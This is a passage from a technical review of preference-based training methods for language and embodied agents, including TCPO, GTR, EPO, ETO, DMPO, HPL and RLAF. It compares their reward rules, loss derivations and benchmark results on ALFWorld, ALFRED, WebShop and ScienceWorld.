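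No experiment varies the 50 points for success, the penalty for invalid actions or the discount factor. The comparison with PPO does not isolate the effect of the rule either, because the RL4VLM reward also gives points for subgoals, and PPO lacks both the weighting and the constraint. A useful test would keep the loss fixed and rank the same attempts by success alone, by success and invalid actions, and by the share of goal-conditions met. It would also help to know how often each trained agent chose an invalid action, since the penalty is meant to reduce these, but Jiao and colleagues do not report it.

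The success half of the rule can't have contributed much on tasks like the chilled mug. TCPO completed only 5.9% of Cool & Place tasks, so about 89% of random pairs of attempts at them would contain two failures.

### Keeping the reward and correcting the reasoning

Two related projects kept the RL4VLM reward and changed how the agent learns to reason. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO and found what they call thought collapse, in which the agent's reasoning lost variety, stopped reflecting what was in front of it and led to poor actions. In one ALFWorld attempt to put a keychain in a safe, the agent kept concluding that the image contained nothing useful and chose "look" in eight of the ten steps shown.

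This reward doesn't penalize "look", so an agent that can't earn the 50 points loses nothing by repeating it. But the penalty is probably not the only cause of the collapse. In Points24, a GymCards game in which the agent builds a formula equal to 24, collapsed agents repeated invalid actions even though they lost a point each time. Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to the lack of any feedback on the agent's reasoning. Neither a 13-billion-parameter model nor twice as many training steps prevented the collapse.

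Wei and colleagues use a second model, GPT-4o, to check the agent's reasoning at every step and rewrite it when it is wrong. The agent learns to imitate the corrected reasoning while PPO trains its actions. They also reward valid formatting and cut off attempts that keep repeating a useless action, so their training signal differs slightly from RL4VLM's. On Points24, they tried a simpler remedy in which a model graded the reasoning numerically. The agent's return rose somewhat but its success rate did not, so the grades were a poor proxy for solving the game. Gradually withdrawing the corrections didn't work well either, and the agent's reasoning could collapse again.

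Calling GPT-4o at every step is expensive. *GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a teacher made by merging the weights of the agent's earlier checkpoints. In one version, the agent imitates the teacher's reasoning text. In another, a KL-divergence penalty lowers the agent's reward when its word probabilities differ from the teacher's.

Both projects removed ALFWorld's text descriptions and made the agent rely on images and a record of its past actions. The figures for the trained agents are the highest values on their training curves.

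| Method | LLaVA 7B, 5,000 steps | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 6% | 8% |
| RL4VLM | 4% | 8% |
| GTR | 17% | 16% |
| GTR-Turbo, imitation | not tested | 12% |
| GTR-Turbo, KL divergence | not tested | 15% |

With this reward, PPO alone did no better than supervised training. GTR's gain could come partly from GPT-4o's knowledge of kitchens, since GPT-4o completed 42% of tasks in the same image-only setting without training on them. GTR-Turbo has no outside teacher, so its rise from 8% to 15% is better evidence that supervising the reasoning helps. It took 78 hours to train, compared with 164 for GTR. Wei and colleagues warn that self-teaching can fail if the starting model succeeds less than 5% of the time.

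These results make it more plausible that TCPO's gain came from how it treats the reasoning. They don't show that TCPO is better than GTR. TCPO scored 26.7% and GTR 17%, but TCPO's agent could read a description of the room. That may matter a lot, since RL4VLM scored 22% in its original setting and 4% without the text.

### Much higher scores from text agents

Success rates on ALFWorld can now be far higher than any of these. *TSBPO* (Yu, Mu and Zhang, 2026) reports 97.8% on tasks in familiar rooms and 96.6% in new ones. Its agent uses Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model than LLaVA 7B, and reads only text. Like TCPO's agent, it receives a list of admissible actions.

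The two results aren't directly comparable. TCPO's agent has to handle images, but it also gets a text description, so the images alone probably don't explain the gap. The starting points were also very different. Yu and colleagues began with supervised training on successful attempts by GPT-5.6-sol, which alone brought their model to about 66% on tasks in familiar rooms. They then ran 175 updates, each with 90 full attempts and up to 120 extra continuations, which is far more practice than TCPO's few thousand steps. They tested the finished agent ten times on each of 274 validation tasks, whereas TCPO's figure comes from training. But they trained each configuration only once, so it is unclear how much their result depends on the random seed.

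TSBPO's reward is also sparse, with 10 points for success, a small penalty for invalid actions, and no points for subgoals. But during training it returns the environment to a state the agent has already visited and samples new continuations from there. These continuations share a real history, as TCPO's pair definition requires, and differences in their outcomes determine the credit for the steps after the split. Yu and colleagues didn't test this feature separately on ALFWorld, so their success rate doesn't measure how much the shared histories contributed.

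## EPO on ALFRED: a learned model ranks the agent's proposals

Environment Preference Optimization (EPO) predates TCPO and uses a trained model for scoring, where TCPO uses a hand-written rule. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) designed EPO for agents that have some annotated demonstrations, more tasks without annotations, and no reward function. When they withheld 90% of ALFRED's annotations, EPO recovered a little over half of the success the agent had lost. Letting the agent read the environment's feedback was simpler and produced a larger gain.

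### Two kinds of feedback

ALFRED contains 8,055 expert demonstrations in 120 simulated rooms, with 25,743 written instructions. Only the training and validation tasks come with the correct subgoals and actions. The rules on the ALFRED leaderboard page allow an agent to use camera images and instructions during testing, but no other simulator data, such as depth. According to the same page, the human success rate in unfamiliar rooms is 91%.

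EPO's agent uses two language models, both based on Llama2-7B. One turns the instructions into subgoals, each with an action type and a target, such as "pick up" and "apple". The other turns these subgoals into low-level actions, while a conventional planner handles navigation. The subgoals' fixed form helps the agent handle loosely worded instructions. For example, one instruction asks for a dog on a desk, but the room contains only a statue of a dog, and the subgoal model outputs "Pickup statue".

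Visual feedback is text that vision models produce from the camera image, either a list of detected objects or a caption. Interaction feedback is the simulator's report of whether it carried out an action. To collect both, the agent explores the room from as many viewpoints as it can and tries to interact with the objects it detects. The prompt then includes a list of the objects it handled successfully.

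Since ALFRED's simulator can compute a reward, the absence of a reward function is a condition that Zhao and colleagues imposed on the agent.

### Learning to score a proposal

The reward model computes

$$\hat r = R_\rho(F, T, P)$$

where $F$ is the feedback in text form, $T$ the task input, $P$ a proposed subgoal or action, and $\rho$ the model's weights. For a subgoal, $T$ consists of the overall goal and the instruction for the current step. The reward model is also based on Llama2-7B, with a classifier on top. It learns to separate correct proposals from incorrect ones, so its score serves as an estimate of how likely a proposal is to be correct.

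In Zhao and colleagues' example, the feedback is that a cup and an apple are on the counter, and the instruction is to pick up the red apple to the left of the cup. The positive output, "Pick up object apple", comes from the annotation. A negative output, such as "Pick up object cup", is drawn at random from the possible outputs. Each annotated subgoal yields two negatives, apparently one with a wrong action type and one with a wrong target.

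The reward model for low-level actions learns from real failures instead of random ones. The agent tries different positions and interactions until its intended action succeeds. The actions that led to success become positive examples, and the unsuccessful actions become negative ones.

### From scores to pairs

Suppose the apple instruction now belongs to a task without annotations, and the candidates are "pick up apple", "pick up cup", "open apple" and "pick up sofa". The reward model scores all four against the same feedback and instruction. If "pick up apple" ranks first, training uses three pairs, in which it is preferred to each of the others. With $n$ candidates there are $n-1$ pairs, because EPO pairs only the top-ranked candidate with the rest.

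The order below first place has no effect on training, but ranking the wrong proposal first is harmful. If "pick up cup" scores highest, it becomes the preferred output in all three pairs, one of which trains the agent to choose the cup over the apple.

In EPO, both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt, so the prompt-dependent term in the DPO derivation cancels, whereas it may not in TCPO. EPO also avoids most of the credit assignment problem because the reward model scores each proposal directly.

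### Why the loss also imitates

EPO adds an imitation term to the DPO loss. In slightly tidied notation, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(p_w \mid T)\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

where $p_w$ is the top-ranked proposal and the reference model inside $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the agent after supervised training. The first term treats the top-ranked proposal as if it were an annotation.

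Zhao and colleagues added the imitation term because DPO only widens the gap between two outputs and doesn't force the model to make the preferred one more likely. Suppose the supervised model gives the preferred subgoal a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.2, and training lowers these to 0.3 and 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, although the preferred subgoal is now half as likely. The lost probability must go to other outputs, perhaps including a subgoal with no target, which the low-level model can't use. The imitation term rises from 0.51 to 1.20, so the total loss goes up, which discourages this change. Zhao and colleagues list keeping the output in the required format as one of their aims.

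Zhao and colleagues also justify the combined loss by noting that the reward model's labels may be wrong. This reason is less convincing, because when the top-ranked proposal is wrong, the imitation term trains the agent to copy it, while DPO alone would only train the agent to prefer it to the alternatives.

### What feedback and preference training each added

The ablations use ALFRED's validation tasks, 821 in new rooms and 820 in familiar ones. In the first group below, the subgoal model has only supervised training, and a hard-coded program chooses the low-level actions. In the second group, the subgoal model stays the same and the method of choosing low-level actions changes.

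| What varied | Setting | Success, new rooms | Success, familiar rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback for the subgoal model | None | 43.97% | 40.36% |
| | Visual only | 47.38% | 43.17% |
| | Interaction only | 53.83% | 49.39% |
| | Both | 53.34% | 50.36% |
| Choice of low-level actions | Hard-coded program | 53.83% | 49.39% |
| | Supervised model, no feedback | 29.07% | 27.07% |
| | Supervised model with feedback | 51.16% | 47.44% |
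| | Model with feedback and EPO | 55.42% | 53.41% |

Interaction feedback improved the subgoal model by about 9 to 10 points without any preference training. In new rooms, combining it with captions worked slightly worse than using interaction feedback alone, although Zhao and colleagues describe the combination as best. The captions seem to add little once the agent has feedback on which objects it can handle.

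For low-level actions, feedback added 22 points in new rooms, and EPO added about 4 more. In most of the demonstrations, the expert can pick up an object without opening anything first. An agent that only imitates them may try to take a pen out of a closed drawer, and feedback that the action failed can prompt it to do something else. The EPO version also trained on data that the agent gathered through interaction, so the extra 4 points don't isolate the effect of the preference loss.

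A separate experiment varied the share of training data with annotations:

| Share annotated | Supervised, new rooms | EPO, new rooms | Supervised, familiar rooms | EPO, familiar rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.83% | 54.81% | 49.39% | 50.24% |
| 90% | 52.86% | 54.45% | 48.41% | 49.88% |
| 10% | 46.89% | 50.91% | 43.05% | 46.68% |

The supervised scores with full annotation match those of the hard-coded program exactly, so these runs probably used that program and changed only the subgoal model. With all the annotations, EPO's gain in new rooms is 8 tasks out of 821, which could easily be chance. With 10% of the annotations, the gain is 33 tasks in new rooms and 30 in familiar ones. These larger gains are harder to attribute to chance, though Zhao and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs.

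It is unclear whether the preference pairs produced this gain. The experiment compares supervised training with the full EPO loss, and no run uses DPO alone or the imitation term alone. Imitating the top-ranked proposals might have achieved most of the improvement without any rejected outputs. This is a form of self-training, in which a model learns from labels that another model predicted. The subgoal reward model also had no more information than the agent, since both learned from the same annotated tasks and received the feedback.

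Zhao and colleagues also tried EPO on BabyAI, a grid world with written goals. Success rose from 74.1% for a baseline without feedback to 97.8% for EPO with a tenth of the annotations, and to 99.1% with all of them. The baseline lacked both feedback and EPO, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed either.

### The leaderboard result and what followed

On the ALFRED test set, the full system completed 62.35% of tasks in new rooms and 64.79% in familiar ones. The best earlier results in the comparison were 50.36% and 53.23%. EPO ranked first on the public leaderboard in 2024. None of the ablations matched the full system's results. This may be partly because only the full system applied EPO to both models, but the test tasks may also have suited it better.

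Exploration may have contributed too. ALFRED also has a version of the success rate that gives less credit when the agent's path is longer than the expert's. Under this weighting, EPO kept 83% of its success rate in new rooms, while CAPEAM, the strongest earlier method there, kept 43%. An agent that toured the whole room during the task could hardly have stayed so close to the expert's path, so EPO's exploration probably happened beforehand and didn't count toward the path length. CAPEAM's agent has to search for unseen objects during the task. Zhao and colleagues consider the comparison fair because all the methods had access to the same information.

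A later paper, *ESCAPE* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026), reports 65.09% in familiar rooms, 0.3 points above EPO, and 60.79% in new rooms, about 1.6 points below it. *RePlan-Bot* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also claims the best results on ALFRED, with 52.05% in familiar rooms and 47.61% in new ones. Neither paper includes EPO in its comparison, so a claim to the best results on ALFRED is worth checking against the list of methods it covers. The leaderboard no longer settles such questions, because Ai2, which hosted it, announced that it would archive the site in mid-May 2025 and accept no new submissions.

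### What the ranking can miss

EPO ranks individual proposals without considering whether the whole task succeeded. For example, an agent that has to chill a mug and put it in a cabinet might skip the fridge. "Put mug in cabinet" could then get the highest score while the mug is still warm, because it fits the instruction for the last step. The subgoal reward model's inputs include no record of earlier subgoals, so it is unlikely to detect the skipped step.

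This matters more on long tasks. *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) analysed the failures of FLARE, another ALFRED agent that plans with a language model. Planning errors accounted for about 39% of failures when the correct plan had at most seven steps, and about 69% when it was longer. EPO's failures may differ, but because it checks one subgoal at a time, it does not directly correct a bad sequence of subgoals.

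In the apple example, the simulator's acceptance of an action also doesn't show that the action is correct, since the agent could pick up the cup as easily as the apple. The reward model can distinguish the two only by using the instruction. Errors in the subgoal model also affect the ranking of low-level actions. If the subgoal is wrongly "pick up cup", the low-level reward model favours actions that help the agent pick up the cup.

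The random negatives may not teach the subgoal reward model to make such close distinctions. If the wrong target were drawn uniformly from ALFRED's 82 object types, excluding the correct one, it would be the cup about once in 81 draws. Most negatives would name something like a sofa, which the reward model could reject simply because no sofa appears in the feedback or the instruction. That shortcut fails when both objects are on the counter and in the instruction. The candidates that EPO later ranks come partly from a trained agent, whose mistakes are likely to be more plausible than a random object. Using that agent's wrong proposals on annotated tasks as negatives would match those candidates more closely.

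The shortcut can still be useful. In one case, the instruction led the baseline agent to look for a "cup" when the environment contained an object labelled "mug", and the agent trained with EPO chose the mug. Checking that the target exists is enough to make this correction. Gong and colleagues make the same correction without preference training, by having a language model revise the subgoals when the agent is taking too long. Removing that component, which also fills in missing steps, lowered their system's score by about 3 points.

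Zhao and colleagues report no accuracy figure for either reward model. The gain with 10% of the annotations is indirect evidence that the subgoal rankings were reasonably good, since copying mostly wrong proposals would probably have made the agent worse. Zhao and colleagues could easily have checked this directly by counting how often the top-ranked proposal matched the correct subgoal. The "unannotated" tasks in that experiment came from ALFRED's training set, which includes the correct subgoals.

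## ETO and DMPO: ranking attempts by an environment's partial score

Some environments calculate a partial score, so a developer can rank attempts without writing a scoring rule, which TCPO requires, or training a reward model, which EPO requires. Two methods from 2024 use such environments. ETO (exploration-based trajectory optimization) compares an agent's attempts with expert ones by final score. DMPO (direct multi-turn preference optimization) changes the loss used to train on the resulting pairs. When the expert attempt in ETO has full marks, it beats every imperfect attempt, so the size of the partial score doesn't affect the ranking.

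### Two environments that keep score

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The agent gets an instruction, searches the shop, opens product pages and eventually buys something. The purchase ends the attempt and earns a score:

$$r = r_{\text{type}}\cdot\frac{\text{attributes matched}+\text{options matched}+\text{price term}}{\text{attributes wanted}+\text{options wanted}+1}$$

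The price term is 1 if the product is within the price limit and 0 otherwise.

One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. WebShop stores this as two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one colour option and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. An agent that buys suitable sneakers but doesn't select the colour scores 3/4. The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score when the product is the wrong kind. Without it, butter could score well on a request for plant-based meat, because both may be cruelty-free and non-GMO. According to *ExpeL* (2023), the factor depends on the words shared by the titles of the purchased and requested products.

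A careless purchase can earn a good part of this score. Yao and colleagues wrote a program that pastes the whole instruction into the search box and buys the first result without choosing any options. It averaged 45.6 points out of 100 but fully satisfied only 9.6% of the instructions.

*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) simulates school science experiments in text. Each task has required goals and between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove. Meeting any of them raises the score, which runs from 0 to 1. In one task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It selects the fork as the object of the experiment, wires it into a circuit with a light bulb, and sees the bulb light up. The score passes through values such as 0.5 and 0.7 and reaches 1 when the agent puts the fork in the blue box for conductive objects.

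This score measures progress unevenly because the optional subgoals follow one standard solution and the first required goal may be far from the start. *AgentBoard* (2024), an evaluation suite for agents, replaced ScienceWorld's subgoals with its own, partly because an agent could get only a very low score until it reached a distant goal.

### How ETO forms its pairs

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) first train an agent to imitate expert attempts, then have it attempt each training task once. For each task, they compare the agent's final score with the expert's, label the higher-scoring attempt as preferred, and discard the pair if the scores are equal. They then train the agent on the remaining pairs with DPO, using the agent from before this round as the reference model. The improved agent can attempt the same tasks again to produce pairs for another round.

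The preferred attempt can be the expert's or the agent's. Some of the WebShop expert attempts come from GPT-4, and Song and colleagues kept those that scored above 0.7. If the expert scored 0.75 on the sneakers and the agent scored 1, the agent's attempt is preferred. If the expert scored 1, the agent's attempt is rejected whether it missed the colour or bought an unrelated product, and DPO ignores the size of the gap between the scores.

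This is why ETO also works on ALFWorld, which reports only success or failure. ETO ranks a failed attempt at the chilled mug task below a successful expert attempt, so the developer never has to rank two failures. However, someone must supply an expert attempt for every training task. ETO's comparison also ignores invalid actions and length, so two successes tie even if one took three times as long.

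### What ETO achieved

Song and colleagues mainly used Llama-2-7B-Chat. They compared ETO with imitation alone, with PPO, and with rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), in which the agent also imitates its own successful attempts. The new ScienceWorld tasks differ from the training tasks in some critical way. For example, an agent that learned to boil water may have to boil lead.

| Test tasks | Measure | Imitation | RFT | PPO | ETO |
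|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Average score | 63.1 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| | Success rate | 33.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 37.5% |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | Average score | 67.4 | 71.6 | 59.4 | 73.8 |
| | Success rate | 70.6% | 73.2% | 68.5% | 80.3% |
| ScienceWorld, new | Average score | 53.0 | 54.3 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| | Success rate | 73.5% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 78.2% |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | Success rate | 60.0% | 62.9% | 22.1% | 68.6% |
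| ALFWorld, new rooms | Success rate | 67.2% | 66.4% | 29.1% | 72.4% |

ETO led on every measure, though some of the margins were only a few tasks. On WebShop it completed 9 more of the 200 test tasks than imitation alone, and Song and colleagues report no error bars. The WebShop score also rose with two other base models, by 4.4 points for Llama-2-13B and 6.1 for Mistral-7B, so the gain is less likely to be due to chance.

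ETO's largest gain in score, 12 points on new ScienceWorld tasks, came with a rise of only 4.7 points in the success rate. On those tasks, the imitation agent's average score was lower than its success rate, because ScienceWorld can count an attempt as successful when its score is below 1. The agent's successful attempts averaged at most 0.72, which assumes that all its failures scored zero. Much of ETO's gain there probably comes from meeting more subgoals rather than completing more tasks. A developer who ranks attempts by this score could also place a successful attempt below a failure that met more subgoals.

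ETO raised scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld for two rounds, but they later declined. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and after the second the agent did worse than with imitation alone. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round reuses the same tasks and expert attempts.

Song and colleagues also tried pairs of single steps. They replayed the expert's attempt up to a given step, let the agent finish from there, and used the final score to label the two actions at that step. These pairs share a history, as the DPO derivation requires, but training on them produced a worse agent. With the same training settings as for whole attempts, the WebShop score dropped to 8.3. Gentler settings gave 62.8, about the same as imitation alone. They suspect that the final score doesn't measure a single action accurately enough. An agent can choose well at one step and still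 fail because of a later mistake.

### Training without expert attempts

Without expert attempts, the model's own attempts can be ranked only by their partial scores. Song and colleagues tested this on WebShop with the untuned Llama model, which averaged 17.9 points. They sampled several attempts at each instruction from the model and paired them by score. Training on these pairs lowered the average to 12.5. Using RFT instead, which trains the model to imitate its own successes, raised the average to 48.4, and applying ETO after RFT raised it to 51.2.

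The average score was 17.9 points, so even the preferred attempt in a typical pair was probably poor. RFT also directly raises the probability of the good attempts, as EPO's imitation term does. The best result without experts was still 12 points below the same model's score after imitating them, so on this evidence a partial score is a poor substitute for demonstrations.

### Why the DPO derivation is harder over many turns

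Song and colleagues apply DPO as if the whole attempt were one reply to the instruction, so the $Z$ term cancels between two attempts at the same task. This is valid only if an action always has the same effect, as it does with WebShop's search engine and page links. In a random environment, the ideal mix of attempts would contain more of the lucky ones, which an agent can't bring about because it can't choose how the environment responds.

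Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) analyze the problem turn by turn in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. At each turn, $Z$ depends on the agent's current state. Two attempts at a task soon reach different states, so their $Z$ terms don't cancel, as with TCPO's pairs from different histories. Shi and colleagues conclude that DPO is unsuited to multi-turn tasks. That conclusion seems too strong for a deterministic environment like WebShop.

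DMPO replaces DPO's penalty on drift in the agent's action probabilities with a penalty on drift in the state-action occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of turns that an agent spends in each state taking each action. These shares add up to 1 over all states and actions together, so the whole environment has only one $Z$.

That constant still enters the sum at every turn, so a six-turn attempt would contain more of it than a three-turn attempt. DMPO therefore divides each attempt's sum by the total of its discount weights, $1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}$. Each attempt then contains the constant once, so it cancels. Shi and colleagues concede that the result is an approximation, because there may be no agent that can produce the ideal occupancy measure.

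### The turn weights

The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\log\rho_t^w-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\log\rho_t^l\Big)\Big]$$

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the probability ratio from the DPO loss, taken for the action at turn $t$. $T$ is the number of turns, and $t$ counts from 0. Plain DPO over whole attempts is the same formula with every weight equal to 1.

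The weights fall with each turn because the probability of reaching a state depends on all the actions before it, so each action contributes to its own term in the sum and every later one. With gamma at 0.9, the second turn of a three-turn attempt has a weight of $0.9 \times (1-0.81)/(1-0.729)$, or 0.63.

| Turn | 3 turns, gamma 0.9 | 6 turns, gamma 0.9 | 3 turns, gamma 0.5 | 6 turns, gamma 0.5 |
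|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 4 | – | 0.42 | – | 0.11 |
| 5 | – | 0.27 | – | 0.05 |
| 6 | – | 0.13 | – | 0.02 |

Suppose a three-turn attempt buys the right sneakers without selecting the colour and scores 0.75, while a six-turn attempt compares products, selects the colour and scores 1. The six-turn attempt is preferred at any gamma, because the label comes from the undiscounted final scores. Gamma only changes how much each action counts in the training update. If the developer discounted the scores before comparing them, as TCPO appears to do, the label could change. With gamma at 0.5, the three-turn attempt would be preferred, with a score of 0.19 against 0.03.

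Early turns get more weight even when the decisive action came late. If the six-turn agent selected the colour at turn 5, that action has a weight of 0.27, while its opening search has a weight of 1. If both attempts began with the same search, that turn cancels, since the first weight is always 1. A shared second action doesn't quite cancel, because its weight is 0.79 in one attempt and 0.63 in the other. The loss therefore slightly favours the shared action, simply because the preferred attempt was longer. Under plain DPO, shared opening actions cancel exactly.

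No value of gamma makes DMPO equivalent to plain DPO over whole attempts. As gamma approaches 1, the weights for three turns approach 1, 2/3 and 1/3. As gamma approaches 0, only the first turn counts.

### Noisy pairs and long rejected attempts

Shi and colleagues always pair an expert attempt, which is preferred, with an attempt by the imitation-trained agent, which is rejected. The agent often repeated actions or wrote meaningless words. They used these attempts as rejected halves in their "noisy" experiments and filtered them out in their "clean" experiments. The table gives average scores out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. In the clean experiments, ETO represents plain DPO.

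| Test tasks | DPO, noisy | DMPO, noisy | ETO, clean | DMPO, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 64.1 | 66.6 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar | 60.1 | 61.9 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
| ScienceWorld, new | 57.6 | 58.4 | 61.1 | 61.7 |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 47.4 | 43.3 | not tested | not tested |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 54.0 | 55.0 | not tested | not tested |

With noisy pairs, DMPO beat DPO by 0.5 to 2.5 points in eight of ten comparisons across Llama and Mistral. It lost the other two, both in ALFWorld's familiar rooms. Filtering the rejected attempts made more difference than changing the loss, raising DMPO's score by 3.5 points on WebShop and by 10.5 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks.

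With clean pairs, DMPO and ETO scored almost the same on WebShop. DMPO led by 3.9 points on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, but that lead depends on ETO scores that Shi and colleagues apparently produced themselves. Song and colleagues had reported ETO scores of 73.8 and 65.0 on ScienceWorld, both higher than DMPO's.

Shi and colleagues also divided the noisy rejected attempts into three equal-sized groups by length and trained Mistral on ScienceWorld with each group. DPO's score fell quickly as the rejected attempts got longer, while DMPO's held up. Plain DPO adds up every action at full weight, so dozens of repeated commands can dominate a pair. Shi and colleagues credit DMPO's length normalization for the difference, but DMPO also gives less weight to late turns, where an agent stuck in a loop does most of its repeating. No experiment separates the two effects. On WebShop, a smaller gamma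 worked best with noisy pairs and a larger one with clean pairs, which suggests that the lower weight on late turns matters too. These tests vary the length of the training attempts. ProCredit tests on AppWorld whether discounting changes the length of the attempts an agent makes after training.

### Groups of actions as a middle level

Comparing whole attempts doesn't show where one went wrong, and Song and colleagues found single steps hard to judge. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) adds groups of actions between these two levels, such as "go to the sink and wash the apple". Its method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), trains on pairs of whole attempts, pairs of action groups, and pairs that branch at a single step.

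GPT-4o forms the groups by dividing an expert attempt into subtasks. Gao and colleagues also tested simpler divisions, such as groups of three actions. For each expert group, the imitation-trained agent starts from the same history and produces an alternative group of the same length, and the expert's group is the preferred one in the pair.

Each group also gets a score, which is the agent's average final result over several attempts to finish the task from the point where the group ends. In one example, the agent has just washed an apple that belongs in the fridge. It finishes the task in two of three attempts, so the washing group scores 0.67. This gives ALFWorld a kind of partial score, even though the environment reports only success. A group earns credit only if it leaves this particular agent more likely to succeed, which is harder to achieve by luck than meeting a goal-condition.

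The scores are rough, though. Gao and colleagues used five tries per group in their experiments, so the scores of two groups that each lead to success half the time would differ by 0.4 or more in about a third of cases. The method also needs an agent that sometimes succeeds, since otherwise every group scores zero.

Training starts with short groups that have a large gap between the two scores, then adds somewhat longer groups and those with smaller gaps, and finally uses all the pairs. The loss adds an imitation term to the three DPO losses.

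The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three random seeds. IPR is an earlier method that uses step pairs, and InterCode-SQL is a database query benchmark that scores an answer by its overlap with the correct records.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop score | InterCode-SQL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 67.6% | 73.6% | 60.6 | 66.7 |
| ETO | 72.6% | 77.9% | 61.9 | 68.3 |
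| IPR | 73.1% | 78.1% | 62.0 | 68.9 |
| HPL, groups by GPT-4o | 82.6% | 84.1% | 63.0 | 70.4 |

HPL beat ETO and IPR by 6 to 10 points on ALFWorld but by only 1 or 2 on the other benchmarks. ALFWorld is the only one that gives no partial score, so an estimated score could help most there. ALFWorld attempts can also run to 30 turns, compared with 10 on the others, which may explain the difference equally well.

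Gao and colleagues show two attempts at the chilled mug task. The IPR agent finds a mug, puts it in the cabinet while it is still warm, and declares the task complete. It then issues useless commands until it runs out of steps. The HPL agent takes the mug to the fridge first and succeeds.

When harder pairs were not introduced gradually, HPL's average across the benchmarks fell from 67.8 to 65.3, still above IPR's 63.8. Removing the group pairs reduced performance more than removing either of the other kinds.

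Gao and colleagues also give a proof that a suitable group length reduces the variance of the loss while adding little bias. The proof has little bearing on their experiments, because with gamma at 0.99, their $\beta$ of 0.3, a maximum reward of 1 and a permitted bias of 0.1, their formula gives a group length of 637 actions.

HPL also requires many model calls to generate its data. For the smaller Qwen model on ALFWorld, ETO needed about 30,000 calls and IPR about 750,000. HPL's groups took roughly 200,000 more, on top of those for the attempt and step pairs, so the full method uses over 30 times as many calls as ETO. Gao and colleagues do not test how well ETO would perform with the same number of calls, nor do they compare HPL with DMPO.

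## RLAF: counting subgoals with an automaton

HPL estimated partial scores for ALFWorld by running the agent many times. Scoring takes less computation when the developer already knows the order in which an agent must reach its subgoals. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) writes that order into an automaton, counts the subgoals each attempt completed, and ranks attempts by the count and the distance to the next subgoal. It then fits a reward function to the ranked pairs. Its agents are small reinforcement learners in grid worlds and simple simulations, not language models.

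### How an automaton records progress

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is always in one of a fixed number of states. It reads events one at a time, and its current state and the latest event together determine its next state. Formally it consists of a set of states $Q$, a starting state $q_0$, an alphabet of possible events $\Sigma$, a transition function $\delta$ and a set of accepting states $F$, which mark the task as complete. For an agent that has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, four states are enough:

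| State | Progress so far | Event that changes the state | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | Nothing | Agent takes the key | $q_1$ |
| $q_1$ | Has the key | Agent opens the door | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$ | Door is open | Agent reaches the goal | $q_3$ |
| $q_3$ | Task complete (accepting) | – | – |

Any other event leaves the automaton's state unchanged. The developer also needs a labelling function, which translates the simulator's raw state into events such as "has the key".

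Suppose the agent is standing in front of the door. We can't tell from its position whether it has picked up the key, but we can from the automaton's state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) has a similar example in which an agent must bring coffee to an office. Arriving at the office should earn a reward only if the agent collected the coffee first, so the reward depends on the agent's history as well as its location. RLAF gives the agent the pair $(s,q)$, where $s$ is the environment's state and $q$ is the automaton's. The agent can then learn to walk to the key when $q = q_0$ and to the door when $q = q_1$.

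The automaton adds no memory if $s$ already contains this information. In Warehouse Robotics, one of RLAF's test environments, the state includes a completion flag for most of the subtasks and a measure of overall progress. The automaton can still rank attempts there, but the environment is a weak test of whether a record of past steps helps the agent.

Automata can also become large. If an agent may collect ten items in any order, the automaton needs 1,024 states, one for every combination of collected items.

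### The subgoal score

The main scoring rule is

$$\text{score}(\tau) = w_s\,N_s(\tau) - w_d\,d(\tau)$$

where $N_s$ is the number of subgoals completed in order, $d$ is the distance from the agent's last position to the next subgoal, and $w_s$ and $w_d$ are weights. In grid worlds, $d$ is the Manhattan distance, which counts horizontal and vertical moves and ignores walls. After the last subgoal, $d$ becomes the distance to the final goal, which the pseudocode doesn't count as a subgoal.

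Here are three invented attempts at the key task on an 8×8 grid, with the key and the door as subgoals:

- **A** takes the key, opens the door and stops in the doorway, 9 squares from the goal.
- **B** takes the key and stops one square short of the door.
- **C** never takes the key. It stops on the same square as B, 6 squares from the key.

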